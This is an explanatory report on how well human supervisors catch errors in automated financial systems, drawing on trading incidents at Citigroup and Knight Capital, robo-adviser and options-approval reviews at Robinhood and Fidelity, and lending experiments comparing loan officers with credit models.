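In November 2020 a trader sent orders to offset the risk of a $12.5 million purchase and noticed that they were taking too long. The trader and a colleague found that the system was mistakenly applying a price limit to them, and removed the limit. A software update had introduced it for clients' orders only, and nobody had told the trading desk. Because the fault slowed trading, the trader had time to investigate, and the firm suffered only a minor loss.

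A more dangerous fault occurred in May 2021, when a client's order caused Citigroup's system to send about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's technical staff got approval from the trading desk and cancelled the original order by 14:45, which stopped the rest. By then the system had generated 1,066,493 orders. Generating that many at 600 a second would take about half an hour, so the fault had probably been running for about ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

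People were the only protection left in that case. A few months earlier, Citigroup had switched off some risk checks because another system was already performing them. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. Citigroup's monitoring staff saw nothing because the disabled control could not produce an alert. This is a good argument for keeping human supervisors alongside automatic limits, and for having some of them rely on a separate source of information, as the exchange did.

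People can also get around a working limit. In May 2018 a client wanted to move a holding of about 3.5 million shares to Citigroup from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number of shares at the same price. The exchange rejected the purchase because it exceeded a limit of €20 million for a single order. Staff split the purchase into two smaller orders and resubmitted them without a price limit. They didn't know about the matching sale, which the exchange had also rejected, and saw that rejection only after the closing auction. Citigroup bought 2 million shares, which pushed up the price, and lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. The monitoring tool did not link the two orders and listed alerts without ranking them by size.

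In two of these Citigroup incidents, the person who found the error had a specific expectation to compare with the screen. The trader in 2020 knew roughly how long the orders should take, and the trader in 2022 knew the risk report should show a position of about $1.1 billion in the opposite direction. The covering desk knew the market was falling but did not know which orders the trader had meant to send. This suggests the person who gave an instruction may be well placed to notice when the result is wrong. But the trader's expectation had also been misleading at 08:54, when the faulty value field happened to display the expected number.

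### Who sets the limits

Automatic limits also depend on human judgement, but at an earlier stage. Citigroup's New York trading desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022. The London desk had no such block until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident. The FCA concluded that one would have cancelled the whole $444 billion basket before any of it reached the market. The limit of 95 percent of average daily volume would also have stopped the whole basket, but the firm applied it only to orders sent to the market by a different route.

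Another control suspended trading in a share if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff loosened its threshold from 5 percent to 15 percent. That may have been reasonable at the time, because a tight limit interrupts many sound trades in a volatile market. But nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On the day of the incident the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4 billion, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more.

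A hard block offers little protection if the people it constrains can change it. In a different system at Citigroup, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. Only 31 of these changes were increases, but the traders did not know they needed approval.

Citigroup had also been warned about its soft blocks. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate, including in the order system that later accepted the $444 billion basket. They warned that erroneous orders might get through and disrupt the market. The same month, the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades. An outside reviewer later found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time and had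 not followed a trade through all of them. Sending an absurdly large test order through a copy of the whole chain of live systems might have revealed the missing block. It would also have tested the monitoring staff with a seeded error, if the firm had let the resulting alerts reach their screens.

Knight had similar gaps. It could automatically shut down certain strategies in one trading group when their losses grew too large, but it had no such control over the firm's total exposure. In October 2011, less than a year before the disaster, one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem, but the SEC criticised it for not considering more broadly whether its systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

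### What the rules demand of supervisors

Britain kept the EU's detailed rules on monitoring trading algorithms after leaving the EU. The FCA's copy of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms to monitor all their algorithmic trading in real time while they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk function must do this. The risk staff must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader.

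The regulation requires an alert to appear within five seconds of the event that triggers it, but sets no such deadline for the people who receive it. They must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must have a process for taking remedial action as soon as possible. At Citigroup the software produced 284 alerts in six seconds and the monitoring staff responded more than half an hour later, so a stricter deadline for the software would have made no difference.

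A single deadline for people to respond would be hard to set, because a minute may be too long for one algorithm and safe for another. A regulator could instead require each firm to estimate how much damage an algorithm might do in a minute, and to show that its staff can respond before losses exceed a set amount. If they can't, the firm would need a lower automatic limit. The rules that the FCA summarises in its Citigroup notice require a firm to have enough trained technical, monitoring, risk and compliance staff, but likewise set no staffing ratio.

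The regulation requires a kill function, or kill switch, that can cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders or only some, so the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. A kill function cannot reverse completed trades. Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its router stopped, and Citigroup had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. Stopping an algorithm can also do harm, so firms must be able to shut it down without disrupting the market.

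Firms must also count how many times an algorithm has applied its strategy and automatically disable the trading system after a set number of repetitions, until a designated employee switches it back on. This less familiar requirement may be more useful when nobody is paying attention, because an inattentive supervisor causes a delay instead of a growing loss. In Baum and Laux's terms, it turns the supervisor from a switch into a gate. Such a counter would suit a fault like Knight's, in which the same instruction kept repeating.

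The rules also make it harder to override a block than Citigroup's pop-up did. If a firm's own controls block an order, it may make a temporary exception for that specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The risk function must verify the exception, and a designated person must authorise it. Citigroup's soft blocks let the trader who had made the mistake dismiss the warnings alone, with a single click. Requiring a second person would not guarantee a careful check, but that person would at least not have just misread the order's value.

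The yearly self-assessment must produce a validation report, which senior management approves. Firms must also test whether their systems can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. The tests also cover the procedures for real-time monitoring, so a firm could use them to check whether its staff keep up when alerts double. The regulation does not require firms to measure how many bad orders staff catch, or how quickly. The article on the yearly assessment is the only one of the regulation's rules on the resilience of trading systems that the FCA has reworded since January 2021. The new wording took effect on 23 October 2025 and still requires the assessment every year.

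### Trading controls since the Citigroup case

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) is the regulator's own account of the ten-firm review that Kirui reported on. All ten firms had adequate automatic controls on orders before they reached the market. Many applied these controls on internal servers, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm.

Human oversight varied more between firms. At some, compliance staff had strong technical knowledge and challenged developers on how their algorithms would behave. At others, staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to question it effectively, and some had a weak understanding of the automatic controls. Some firms had only a few people to investigate a large number of alerts about possible market abuse, which put those staff under significant pressure. Firms without a formal procedure often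 took longer to deal with each alert. Some firms had someone recheck a random sample of the alerts that colleagues had closed, which is a practical way to find out whether reviewers are dismissing alerts too easily.

The review supports the view that firms find it easier to install adequate limits than to maintain knowledgeable supervisors. But it covered only ten firms, and the FCA relied on their self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. The FCA did not report testing the firms' systems with erroneous orders or timing anyone's response. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, the FCA disclosed that it had required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

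Regulators have since put more weight on automatic limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) in February. The briefing draws on a joint exercise by national regulators in 2024, which followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*. Citigroup's erroneous orders had traded in countries including Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. The FCA's *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026), published in March, tells firms to ensure that their trading controls are robust and says the FCA will keep monitoring their use of algorithms.

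ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS. A firm may therefore add a warning that depends on a person's judgement, but it must still have a limit that works without that judgement. ESMA also considers it best practice for firms to consider applying the same controls to non-algorithmic trading. The controls would then cover mistakes like the one at Citigroup, which began when someone typed a number into the wrong box.

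## What happens when a licensed adviser must approve software's advice?

The supervisors at Citigroup and Knight Capital had minutes to act. A representative who approves a robo-adviser's portfolio has an easier job, because nothing happens until they agree and the decision is rarely urgent. Certified supervision ought to work well under those conditions. Canadian regulators expected a registered person to approve every online client's portfolio, while American robo-advisers could operate with little or no such involvement, which makes the two countries a useful comparison. American brokers can also be compared with one another, because some used software alone to decide which customers could trade options, while Fidelity had licensed reviewers check applications after the software.

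### The Canadian model step by step

In 2015 the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA) told firms that their ordinary duties applied whether they met clients in person or through a website. The regulators did not write special rules for online advice. Before launching, a firm had to file its questionnaire, investor profiles and model portfolios, and the regulators' staff examined them, so they could find a fault in the design before it affected anyone.

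The questionnaire is the first check on each client. Clients must answer every question, including how they would behave in various situations, which is used to gauge their tolerance for risk. Some contradictory answers prevent the client from finishing, while others raise a flag that prompts a representative to call.

At most firms, a representative always contacted the client before the firm finished collecting information. Other firms contacted clients only when their answers raised a question or concern. The CSA was warier of the second approach. It asked those firms to show they could identify the clients who needed a call, and it reserved the option of restricting the firms to simple investments.

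In most cases, software then proposes a portfolio for the representative to approve. The system prompts clients to update their information at least once a year, and a representative must review every change and consider whether the portfolio still suits the client.

The firms that regulators had approved by 2015 offered only simple funds and cash, with no borrowing and no bets on falling prices. The CSA considered it comparatively easy to judge whether such portfolios suited a client. Limiting the products also protects clients, much as a hard block does on a trading desk. A careless representative might put a nervous retiree into too many shares, but not into a fund that multiplies its losses with borrowed money.

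The representative's main weakness is that they depend on the form. Suppose a client says they cannot bear losses but want maximum growth. The form can't be submitted with both answers, so the client raises their stated risk tolerance. A representative who sees only the final answers misses the contradiction, which was the best reason to doubt the proposed portfolio. They might discover it by talking to the client or by reading a record of the original answers, which would cost the firm almost nothing to keep.

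Conversations take time, and a representative with too many clients will have fewer of them, but the CSA set no ratio.

### What Ontario's reviews found

In early 2016, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), which regulates the industry in Canada's most populous province, began reviewing online advisers that had operated for more than a year. It published its findings in July 2017 in its *Annual Summary Report for Dealers, Advisers and Investment Fund Managers*. Wealth Professional's *Reviews of online advisors show gaps in know-your-client and suitability requirements* quotes the main findings.

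The deficiencies included "an inadequate ratio" of representatives to clients. Some firms had no evidence that a representative had reviewed and approved the portfolio the software recommended. Some did not always contact clients for the discussion the CSA expected, and others could not show that it had taken place. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, reviewers also found over-reliance on computer-generated model portfolios.

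A missing record does not prove that nobody looked at the portfolio, because a representative may have examined it carefully and failed to make a note.

The questionnaires were also flawed. One asked about a client's liquid assets but not about debts, so a client with $50,000 in savings and $60,000 in credit card debt would appear to have money to invest. Even a representative who read every answer carefully would have agreed with the software's advice, because the answers didn't include the debt.

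The OSC responded with deficiency reports, warning letters and conditions on some firms' registration. According to Wealth Professional, the OSC did not disclose how many firms had deficiencies. The quoted findings concern procedures and records, so they don't show how many clients ended up with unsuitable portfolios.

In 2021 the OSC began another round of reviews, which covered how online advisers collected client information, judged suitability, marketed their services and designed their portfolios. According to the OSC's *Summary Report for Dealers, Advisers and Investment Fund Managers* (2022), these reviews were still under way in October 2022. The OSC said only that it would consider releasing the results when the reviews were finished. The results could show whether representatives' reviews had improved since 2017.

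### Advice without the software

Human advisers also make mistakes when they work without an automated advisor, so an online service should not have to match a perfect adviser. *Client Focused Reforms*, a December 2025 review by the CSA and the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), gives some idea of the ordinary standard. CIRO oversees investment dealers and mutual fund dealers. The review covers 105 firms with a range of business models and is not specific to online advice.

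Many of these firms lacked an adequate process for assessing how much risk a client was willing to take and how much loss the client could afford. Some forms combined the two in a single statement, so a client who was eager to take risks but could not afford losses had no accurate answer to choose. Some firms did not resolve conflicts between a client's risk profile and their age or finances. Others recorded wealth in very wide bands. For a client with financial assets in a $1 million to $5 million band, a $400,000 investment could be anywhere from 8 to 40 percent of those assets.

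The regulators also addressed perfunctory reviews. Firms must update client information periodically, and a note that reads only "no changes" is insufficient without other evidence of a meaningful interaction. This is stricter than requiring a date and a signature, although an adviser could still write a longer note after a perfunctory review.

These problems closely resemble those the OSC found in online questionnaires. Some apparent failures to supervise software may therefore be more general failures to collect good information about clients.

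A week after that review appeared, CIRO invited comments by 31 January 2026 on a plan to expand online advice. The framework could cover both hybrid and automated services. Investment Executive's opinion article *Move cautiously with online advice* criticises CIRO for focusing on barriers to online advice while neglecting the failures it had just documented. Its main argument is that automation amplifies such failures, because one badly designed risk questionnaire can quickly affect thousands of clients without attracting attention.

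That is a serious objection, but centralisation also lets a regulator read one questionnaire and order the firm to correct it for everyone, whereas a thousand human advisers may each make different mistakes. The representative who approves clients one at a time is badly placed to help find faults in the questionnaire. If it omits debts, each case looks normal, and the fault may be visible only to someone who compares many clients or examines the questionnaire itself.

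### Robinhood's approval bots

An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price for a limited time. Some options strategies can lose much more than the customer first put in. American brokers must therefore find out about a customer's finances and objectives before they approve the account for options trading. The process resembles Canadian online advice, although approving an account is not advice about what to buy. The customer fills in a form, software evaluates the answers, and a licensed person is supposed to be responsible for the decision.

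At the commission-free broker Robinhood, written procedures made registered principals responsible for approving options accounts. But FINRA found in 2021 that the firm relied on what it called "option account approval bots", with only limited oversight by principals. The bots often approved customers whose information was inconsistent or illogical. Thousands of customers gained access to options even though they did not meet the firm's criteria or their accounts contained warning signs.

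FINRA fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay about $12.6 million in restitution. The firm neither admitted nor denied the charges. Those sums also covered system outages, misleading information and unreported complaints, so they don't show how much harm the bots caused.

State regulators investigated separately. Rhode Island Department of Business Regulation's *In the Matter of Robinhood Financial LLC* describes an algorithm that decided on applications almost instantly, with no principal or other employee helping to verify what applicants reported about themselves. That goes further than FINRA's "limited oversight", though both descriptions could be accurate if principals supervised the program in general but never looked at an application. Customers the algorithm rejected could change their answers and try again.

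In April 2020 Robinhood began a monthly review of all its options customers to find inconsistencies. In May 2021 it added a weekly inspection and downgraded accounts that did not qualify. These checks can catch what the bots missed, but customers can trade before the next check, so the interval between checks limits how much harm they prevent.

Robinhood also had too little human review of cases its software had already flagged as doubtful. Between June 2016 and November 2018, it approved more than 5.5 million new accounts using a largely automated identity check. The check flagged more than 90,000 of these for potential fraud, including some where the customer's Social Security number belonged to a dead person. Robinhood's system overrode the alerts and opened the accounts without any manual review. The flagged accounts made up less than 2 percent of the total and averaged roughly 100 a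 day, few enough for a small team to check.

### Licensed reviewers at Fidelity

From May 2017 to April 2022, Fidelity, a much larger broker, did have a principal approve or refuse online applications for options trading after a program had screened them, according to FX News Group's *FINRA fines Fidelity Brokerage for flaws in approving customers to trade options*. Fidelity still approved unsuitable customers.

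Fidelity required at least a year of investment experience and counted only experience gained after a customer's eighteenth birthday, so nobody under 19 could qualify. Its program still sent principals applications from younger customers who claimed a year's experience, and the principals reviewed them in batches. FINRA (2023) also found that the program used only the customer's latest application, and that Fidelity did not require reviewers to consider whether the customer had submitted others. Fidelity accepted a $900,000 fine without admitting or denying the findings.

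The Massachusetts Securities Division's *In the Matter of Fidelity Brokerage Services LLC*, a complaint from January 2022, contains far more detail about the reviewers. These are a regulator's allegations, and the regulator selected the examples. There were 51 reviewers at an office in Kentucky, and all had passed a FINRA examination for sales supervisors. Fidelity set a minimum pace for each type of work:

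| Type of application | Expected reviews per hour | Average time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 12 | 5 minutes |
| Electronic, returned after a problem | 50 | 72 seconds |
| Electronic, first review | 300 | 12 seconds |

These are quotas, and the complaint contains no measured review times. It also alleges that a reviewer might spend "as little as a single minute" on an electronic application, which is five times the 12 seconds the quota allows on average. Twelve seconds may be enough to compare a few figures with a list of requirements, but it is hardly enough to open a customer's earlier applications and compare them.

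The reviewers could see all of a customer's past applications, but Fidelity's process did not require them to look. One customer gave their occupation as "Job". The Division believed this customer was a recent high school graduate who worked at a car oil-change station. Reviewers approved the customer's first application for a lower level of options trading than requested and refused the next two. The day after the second refusal, the customer applied again and reported an income above $100,000, having reported between $20,001 and $50,000 a day earlier. A reviewer approved that application.

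Another customer submitted 13 applications in less than a month, 11 of them within a week. Reviewers approved the first at a lower level than the customer wanted and refused the next 11. Less than a day after one refusal, the customer's job title changed from "Scientist" to "CEO". A reviewer then approved the thirteenth application for a higher level. In a third case, a reviewer cut an account to the lowest level at 7:03 a.m. because the reported income was too low. At 3:18 p.m. that day, a reviewer restored the account's former level based on a new application with a higher income.

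The reviewers did more than rubber-stamp applications. They repeatedly refused them, apparently applying the firm's criteria correctly each time. But in all four of the complaint's detailed examples, they refused or downgraded the customer because a reported figure, such as income or net worth, was too low. A program can make that comparison at least as reliably as a person. The reviewers could have added something by asking why a customer's reported occupation had changed overnight from scientist to chief executive, but Fidelity had not set up the job to make such questions likely.

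Repeated attempts also undermine a good detection rate. Suppose reviewers stop 90 percent of unsuitable applications and each attempt is independent. A customer who applies 11 times has a 69 percent chance of at least one approval:

1 − 0.9<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.69

An unsuitable customer who applies twice has a 19 percent chance of being approved if the attempts are independent, even though the reviewers are equally accurate each time. Real attempts are not independent, and the chance is higher because customers can adjust their answers until they pass. A firm should therefore count the unsuitable customers it stops as well as the unsuitable applications.

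Fidelity had foreseen the problem. In 2016 it prepared training on excessive applications and added to its policy an instruction to watch for customers who kept reapplying with improved finances or experience. According to the complaint, nobody specifically told the reviewers about the instruction or required them to read the policy, and those who testified did not know the training existed. Managers formally stopped enforcing the instruction in July 2018 but left it in the policy for about three more years. In 2020 and 2021 the firm's president certified that Fidelity had processes for testing its policies.

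Fidelity later settled with Massachusetts for $750,000. *Fidelity Fined For "Rubber-Stamping" Options Trading Applications* reports that the consent order includes the quotas of 12 and 300 applications an hour and the finding that reviewers did not have to look beyond the application itself. A Fidelity spokesman said the firm had already improved its approval system.

Most of Fidelity's improvements were changes to the software or the rules around it. FX News Group lists an automated age check, a limit on how often customers could apply, a requirement to certify that the information was accurate, and stronger verification when someone's reported finances or experience changed materially. From June 2021, once an account had two electronic applications within 60 days, the customer could not submit a third. When Massachusetts filed its complaint seven months later, Fidelity still did not require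 reviewers to consult earlier applications.

The harm may have been modest. FINRA acknowledged that only a small number of the customers whom Fidelity should have refused or questioned traded options at levels for which they were ineligible. FINRA did not credit the reviewers for this, and many customers may never have used the access they gained.

### What the human reviewer adds

Brokers have missed contradictions in options applications both with and without human reviewers. TD Ameritrade relied on an automated system, which missed customers' contradictory statements about their trading experience, according to ThinkAdvisor's *TD Ameritrade Hit With $600K FINRA Fine Over Options Trading Approvals* (2024). Fidelity's licensed reviewers missed the same kind of contradiction. In its guidance on opening options accounts, FINRA suggests that firms compare an application with other information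 they hold, including other options applications. A program or a person could do this, but a program would not need extra time for each customer.

Fidelity's reviewers may still have made a difference. Robinhood and Fidelity had different customers, criteria and software, and neither regulator published the share of unsuitable applicants who were approved. Massachusetts counted 20,094 electronic applications that Fidelity approved between March 2020 and June 2021, but not the ones it refused. Enforcement cases are also selected because something went wrong, so they may not be typical.

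Some firms don't keep the records needed to calculate a failure rate. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Supervisory Failures on Options Approvals* describes an unnamed broker that approved most applications automatically, with limited manual review. The firm used pop-ups or error messages to tell ineligible customers that they did not qualify, and for a long period it kept no record of whom it had refused or when. Without that record, a firm cannot easily tell whether an applicant was refused before and has reapplied with more favorable answers.

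None of these settlements or Canadian reviews isolates the supervisor's effect on clients. That would require comparing similar clients who used the same software with and without a human adviser supervising it. The two kinds of Canadian online adviser come close to this comparison, because some always contacted the client and others only when something looked wrong. But firms chose their own approach, and regulators could restrict the second group to simpler investments, so something other than the conversation might explain a difference in clients' results.

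A single firm could run a better test by randomly choosing which of its straightforward cases receive a call. It could compare the two groups on how often the representative changed the proposed portfolio, how well the portfolios suited the clients, and how many clients sold in a panic when markets fell. A representative would still approve every portfolio, so the test would measure the value of the call, not of the approval.

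The firm could test the approval step by adding fictitious clients to the queue whose answers contain known problems. Some problems should be visible on the form, and others only in an earlier application. If representatives caught only the problems on the form, the firm would know to change what it shows them before spending more on training.

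## Do human reviewers improve automated credit decisions?

Credit should be one of the easier places to measure what human reviewers add to an automated advisor, because lenders can see whether borrowers repay, whereas an adviser who approves a portfolio may never learn whether it suited the client. Researchers have run randomised experiments with working lenders to measure this contribution. However, repayment data exist only for loans that were approved.

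### Refusals that nobody can check

Suppose a credit model recommends lending to 800 applicants, and a loan officer refuses 40 of them. The other 760 receive loans, and 70 of them default. Each default costs the lender $3,000, and each repaid loan earns $500. If 12 of the 40 refused applicants would have defaulted, the officer prevented $36,000 in losses and gave up $14,000 in earnings. If only two would have defaulted, the officer prevented $6,000 in losses and gave up $19,000 in earnings. The lender can't tell which happened, because it records 760 loans and 70 defaults either way.

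Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the lender's own decisions determine which applicants get a "label", here repayment or default. Overrides that approve a loan against the model's advice are easier to judge, since the borrower then either repays or defaults. An officer's mistaken approvals therefore come to light while mistaken refusals stay hidden, which gives a cautious officer a reason to refuse too often.

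Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between officers and models. Suppose a model gives low scores to people with irregular incomes, but most of those whom officers approved repaid. If the officers spoke to all of these applicants and approved only the convincing ones, the repayments would make the model look too harsh even if it was right about the rest.

A lender could learn some of the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse. That would cause more defaults and put some people into debt they can't manage. A less harmful method is to assign applications at random to a person or a machine, so that both get similar applicants. Researchers can also build an artificial lending market in which they know how much every applicant would repay.

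### A fair AI and a discriminatory one

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, built such a market for 1,411 banking and human resources (HR) professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment. Their longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), includes separate results for the bankers.

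The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Instead of a loan, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which an investment tripled. Applicants could then send the lender from 0 to 300 units, and sent 108 on average. For the HR half of the experiment, they also added up numbers for five minutes, and their scores stood in for job performance.

The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would do well. The fair model used age, education, income and an interview score. The discriminatory model also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

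Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 successive pairs. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the discriminatory AI's grades. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more or solved more sums.

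The reviewers barely followed either AI. Even when it graded one applicant two levels above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. They followed both AIs equally, although Gaudeul and colleagues had expected them to follow the fair one more often. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

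The bankers would have earned more by obeying:

| Bankers' support | Number of bankers | Average repayment from the applicants they chose | Average repayment from the applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 225 | 109.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 239 | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Discriminatory AI | 241 | 109.8 | 119.8 |

Following every recommendation from the discriminatory AI would have brought in 10 units more per loan. That gap is large relative to the standard deviation of the bankers' own averages, which was about 12 units, but it was worth only 43 cents. Bankers without AI did not do significantly better than chance.

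Without AI, the professionals chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54 percent of the time, and they also tended to favour Germans. The bankers among them showed no significant preference by gender or nationality and gave more weight to income. The fair AI removed the overall preference for women but not German participants' bias against Italian applicants, even though it did not use nationality.

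The discriminatory AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was larger among Italian participants, who, unlike the Germans, had shown no bias against Italians on their own. The AI's effect on women is less clear. The report's summary says the AI introduced a bias against women, but the detailed results describe a weaker bias against men overall and a bias against women only among male participants. These analyses combine bankers with HR staff, so they don't show how much either AI changed the bankers' decisions.

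Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the AI. That is right when the comparison is with professionals working alone, because the discriminatory advice made their choices worse for Italians. But the professionals probably discriminated less than the AI would have by itself, since following every recommendation would have given men a much bigger advantage. They did so by ignoring most of its recommendations, which meant they also lost its useful predictions.

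Participants' accounts did not reliably reflect their behaviour. They rated the fair AI no fairer than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers had explained the difference. Their self-reported reliance on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. A regulator may therefore learn very little by asking reviewers whether they exercise independent judgement.

The experiment resembles lending only loosely. Every applicant had enough money to repay and decided how much to give back, whereas many real borrowers default because they lose a job or a business fails. The bankers saw six coarse facts about each person, couldn't ask questions and had to choose one of the two applicants.

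The AI's advantage may also be inflated. Gaudeul and colleagues tested their models by repeatedly training them on four-fifths of the applicants and checking them on the remaining fifth, but they kept no separate group for a final test. The professionals then judged applicants from the same pool. Gaudeul and colleagues acknowledge that the models might do worse with new people, so the reported accuracy of 92 percent for the discriminatory banking model and 85 percent for the fair one may be too high.

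### When should a reviewer override?

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards, seven of whom also joined workshops. Most didn't know whether their employer had any organised way to prevent discrimination. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. One German participant asked whose perspective the decision was supposed to take and said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people."

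The volunteers also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and for feedback on whether decisions made with its help had turned out well. Thirteen people can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest a problem that better detection would not fix. A reviewer may recognise that a recommendation is discriminatory and still approve it because nobody has told them that discrimination is a reason to refuse.

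The instructions loan officers receive appear to affect the quality of their AI-assisted decisions. In a field experiment, Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, found that officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically instead of accepting them automatically (ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026).

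In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) examined how German lenders handle overrides. After a roundtable with 13 experts, they interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten worked for lenders, and the rest came from organisations such as debt counselling services, the credit agency Schufa and the financial regulator BaFin. The study covered consumer loans of up to about €1 million.

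The lenders' software applied fixed rules and displayed its recommendation as a traffic light. Green meant that staff should generally approve the loan, and red that they should refuse it. Yellow meant that the software had no clear recommendation, so the case went to a risk analyst, who could consider further criteria and decide largely independently. Züger and colleagues regard this as good practice that other fields could copy. The system concentrates analysts' time on doubtful cases, but if the software wrongly marks a case green or red, an analyst may never see it.

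Front-desk staff sometimes catch those mistakes. One adviser described a man whose severance payment easily covered the ten months until his pension began. The rating system would have treated him as having no income. In another case, staff manually processed a home loan for parents on parental leave. According to *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), a summary by HIIG, the Berlin institute that ran the project, front-desk staff have no authority over clear cases and decide only exceptional ones. An unusual applicant therefore depends on an employee who recognises the exception and knows how to get around the software.

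The same freedom can hurt customers. An adviser complained that colleagues in the credit department would turn down a healthy business because the bank had once had a default in that sector. A researcher recalled a lender's representative saying that the bank would refuse even a consumer loan that looked good on paper if the employee had a bad gut feeling. The selective labels problem makes this habit hard to correct, because a bank that always refuses these loans never learns whether they would have been repaid.

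Some employees also mistook the software they supervised for AI, while managers explained that it used fixed rules and no machine learning. The difference affects where a reviewer should look for mistakes. A fixed rule fails predictably when a customer's circumstances don't fit the form, whereas a trained model may have learned a misleading pattern that nobody wrote down.

Züger and colleagues' interviews are good evidence of what a person can know that a form leaves out. They don't show how often that knowledge improves a decision, because the researchers did not measure whether overrides led to better loans.

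### Loan officers against machines

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment at a large car-loan company that randomly assigned applications to human or automated underwriting. The sample in the 2020 working paper was 140,000 applications. Loans underwritten by the machine earned 10.2 percent more profit and had a 6.8 percent lower default rate, so if 10 percent of the human underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3 percent of the machine's would have.

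*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that human underwriters and the machine did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier and more complex loans, the underwriters did worse, while the machine's results stayed fairly stable. The gap was also wider at cut-off points where the underwriters' interests were more likely to conflict with the company's. The paper explains that underwriters had an incentive to price loans too cheaply to win the business.

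Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a comparison of ordinary lending records, but it doesn't show whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Profit per loan and default rates cover only the loans each side made. A lender that approved only its safest applicants could do well on both measures and still earn less in total.

Cases can be difficult for two reasons, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the German practice of sending difficult cases to people. An application with many debts, a long credit history and an unusual loan structure requires combining many figures, which machines do well. The case of the man with the severance payment was difficult because the form had no place for the decisive fact. A person can help in such a case by asking questions, but has little to add when working from the same figures as the program, as Fidelity's options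 reviewers mostly did.

Whether loan officers outperform an algorithm also depends on which algorithm they are compared with. Chen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Liu in which a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a small-business lender. The officers used fewer pieces of information and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones. VoxEU's *Why hire loan officers* summarises an older field study with the opposite result, in which the average officer added three times their own pay in yearly profit compared with an algorithm. But that algorithm used only hard information, meaning facts that a lender can easily record as data, so the officers had the advantage of everything else they knew, though some still lost money.

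### Adding discretion to a model

These contests don't show what a supervisor adds once a lender has a model. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) tested that with 428 lenders and nearly 500,000 borrowers. The lenders were suppliers who let business customers pay later, and they used credit scores and recommended credit limits from the company Credit2B. A random half of the lenders received a slider for adjusting the recommendation to reflect their own expertise and private information.

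The other lenders could still depart from the recommendation, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. After the slider appeared, departures from the recommended limits rose 18 percent more among lenders who had it than among the rest. The lenders with the slider moved credit from some customers to others without lending more overall. Their customers' later payment behaviour and credit scores improved more than those of the other lenders' customers.

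The improvement in credit risk came entirely from private firms with neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms on social media. This fits the idea that people help when they know something the model does not. It also means that discretion may help with fewer borrowers as models draw on more kinds of data, and today's models draw on more than those of 2019 did.

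When several suppliers competed for the same customer, discretion made credit risk worse but also brought in more orders later. A credit manager might therefore count an override as an error when a sales manager would count it as a success. The lender has to decide what overrides should achieve before it can measure how well reviewers use them.

The experiment was short and covered trade credit, which, unlike a bank loan, has no explicit interest rate. One of its authors also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. That doesn't undermine the random assignment, and the finding that discretion often added nothing did not favor the new feature.

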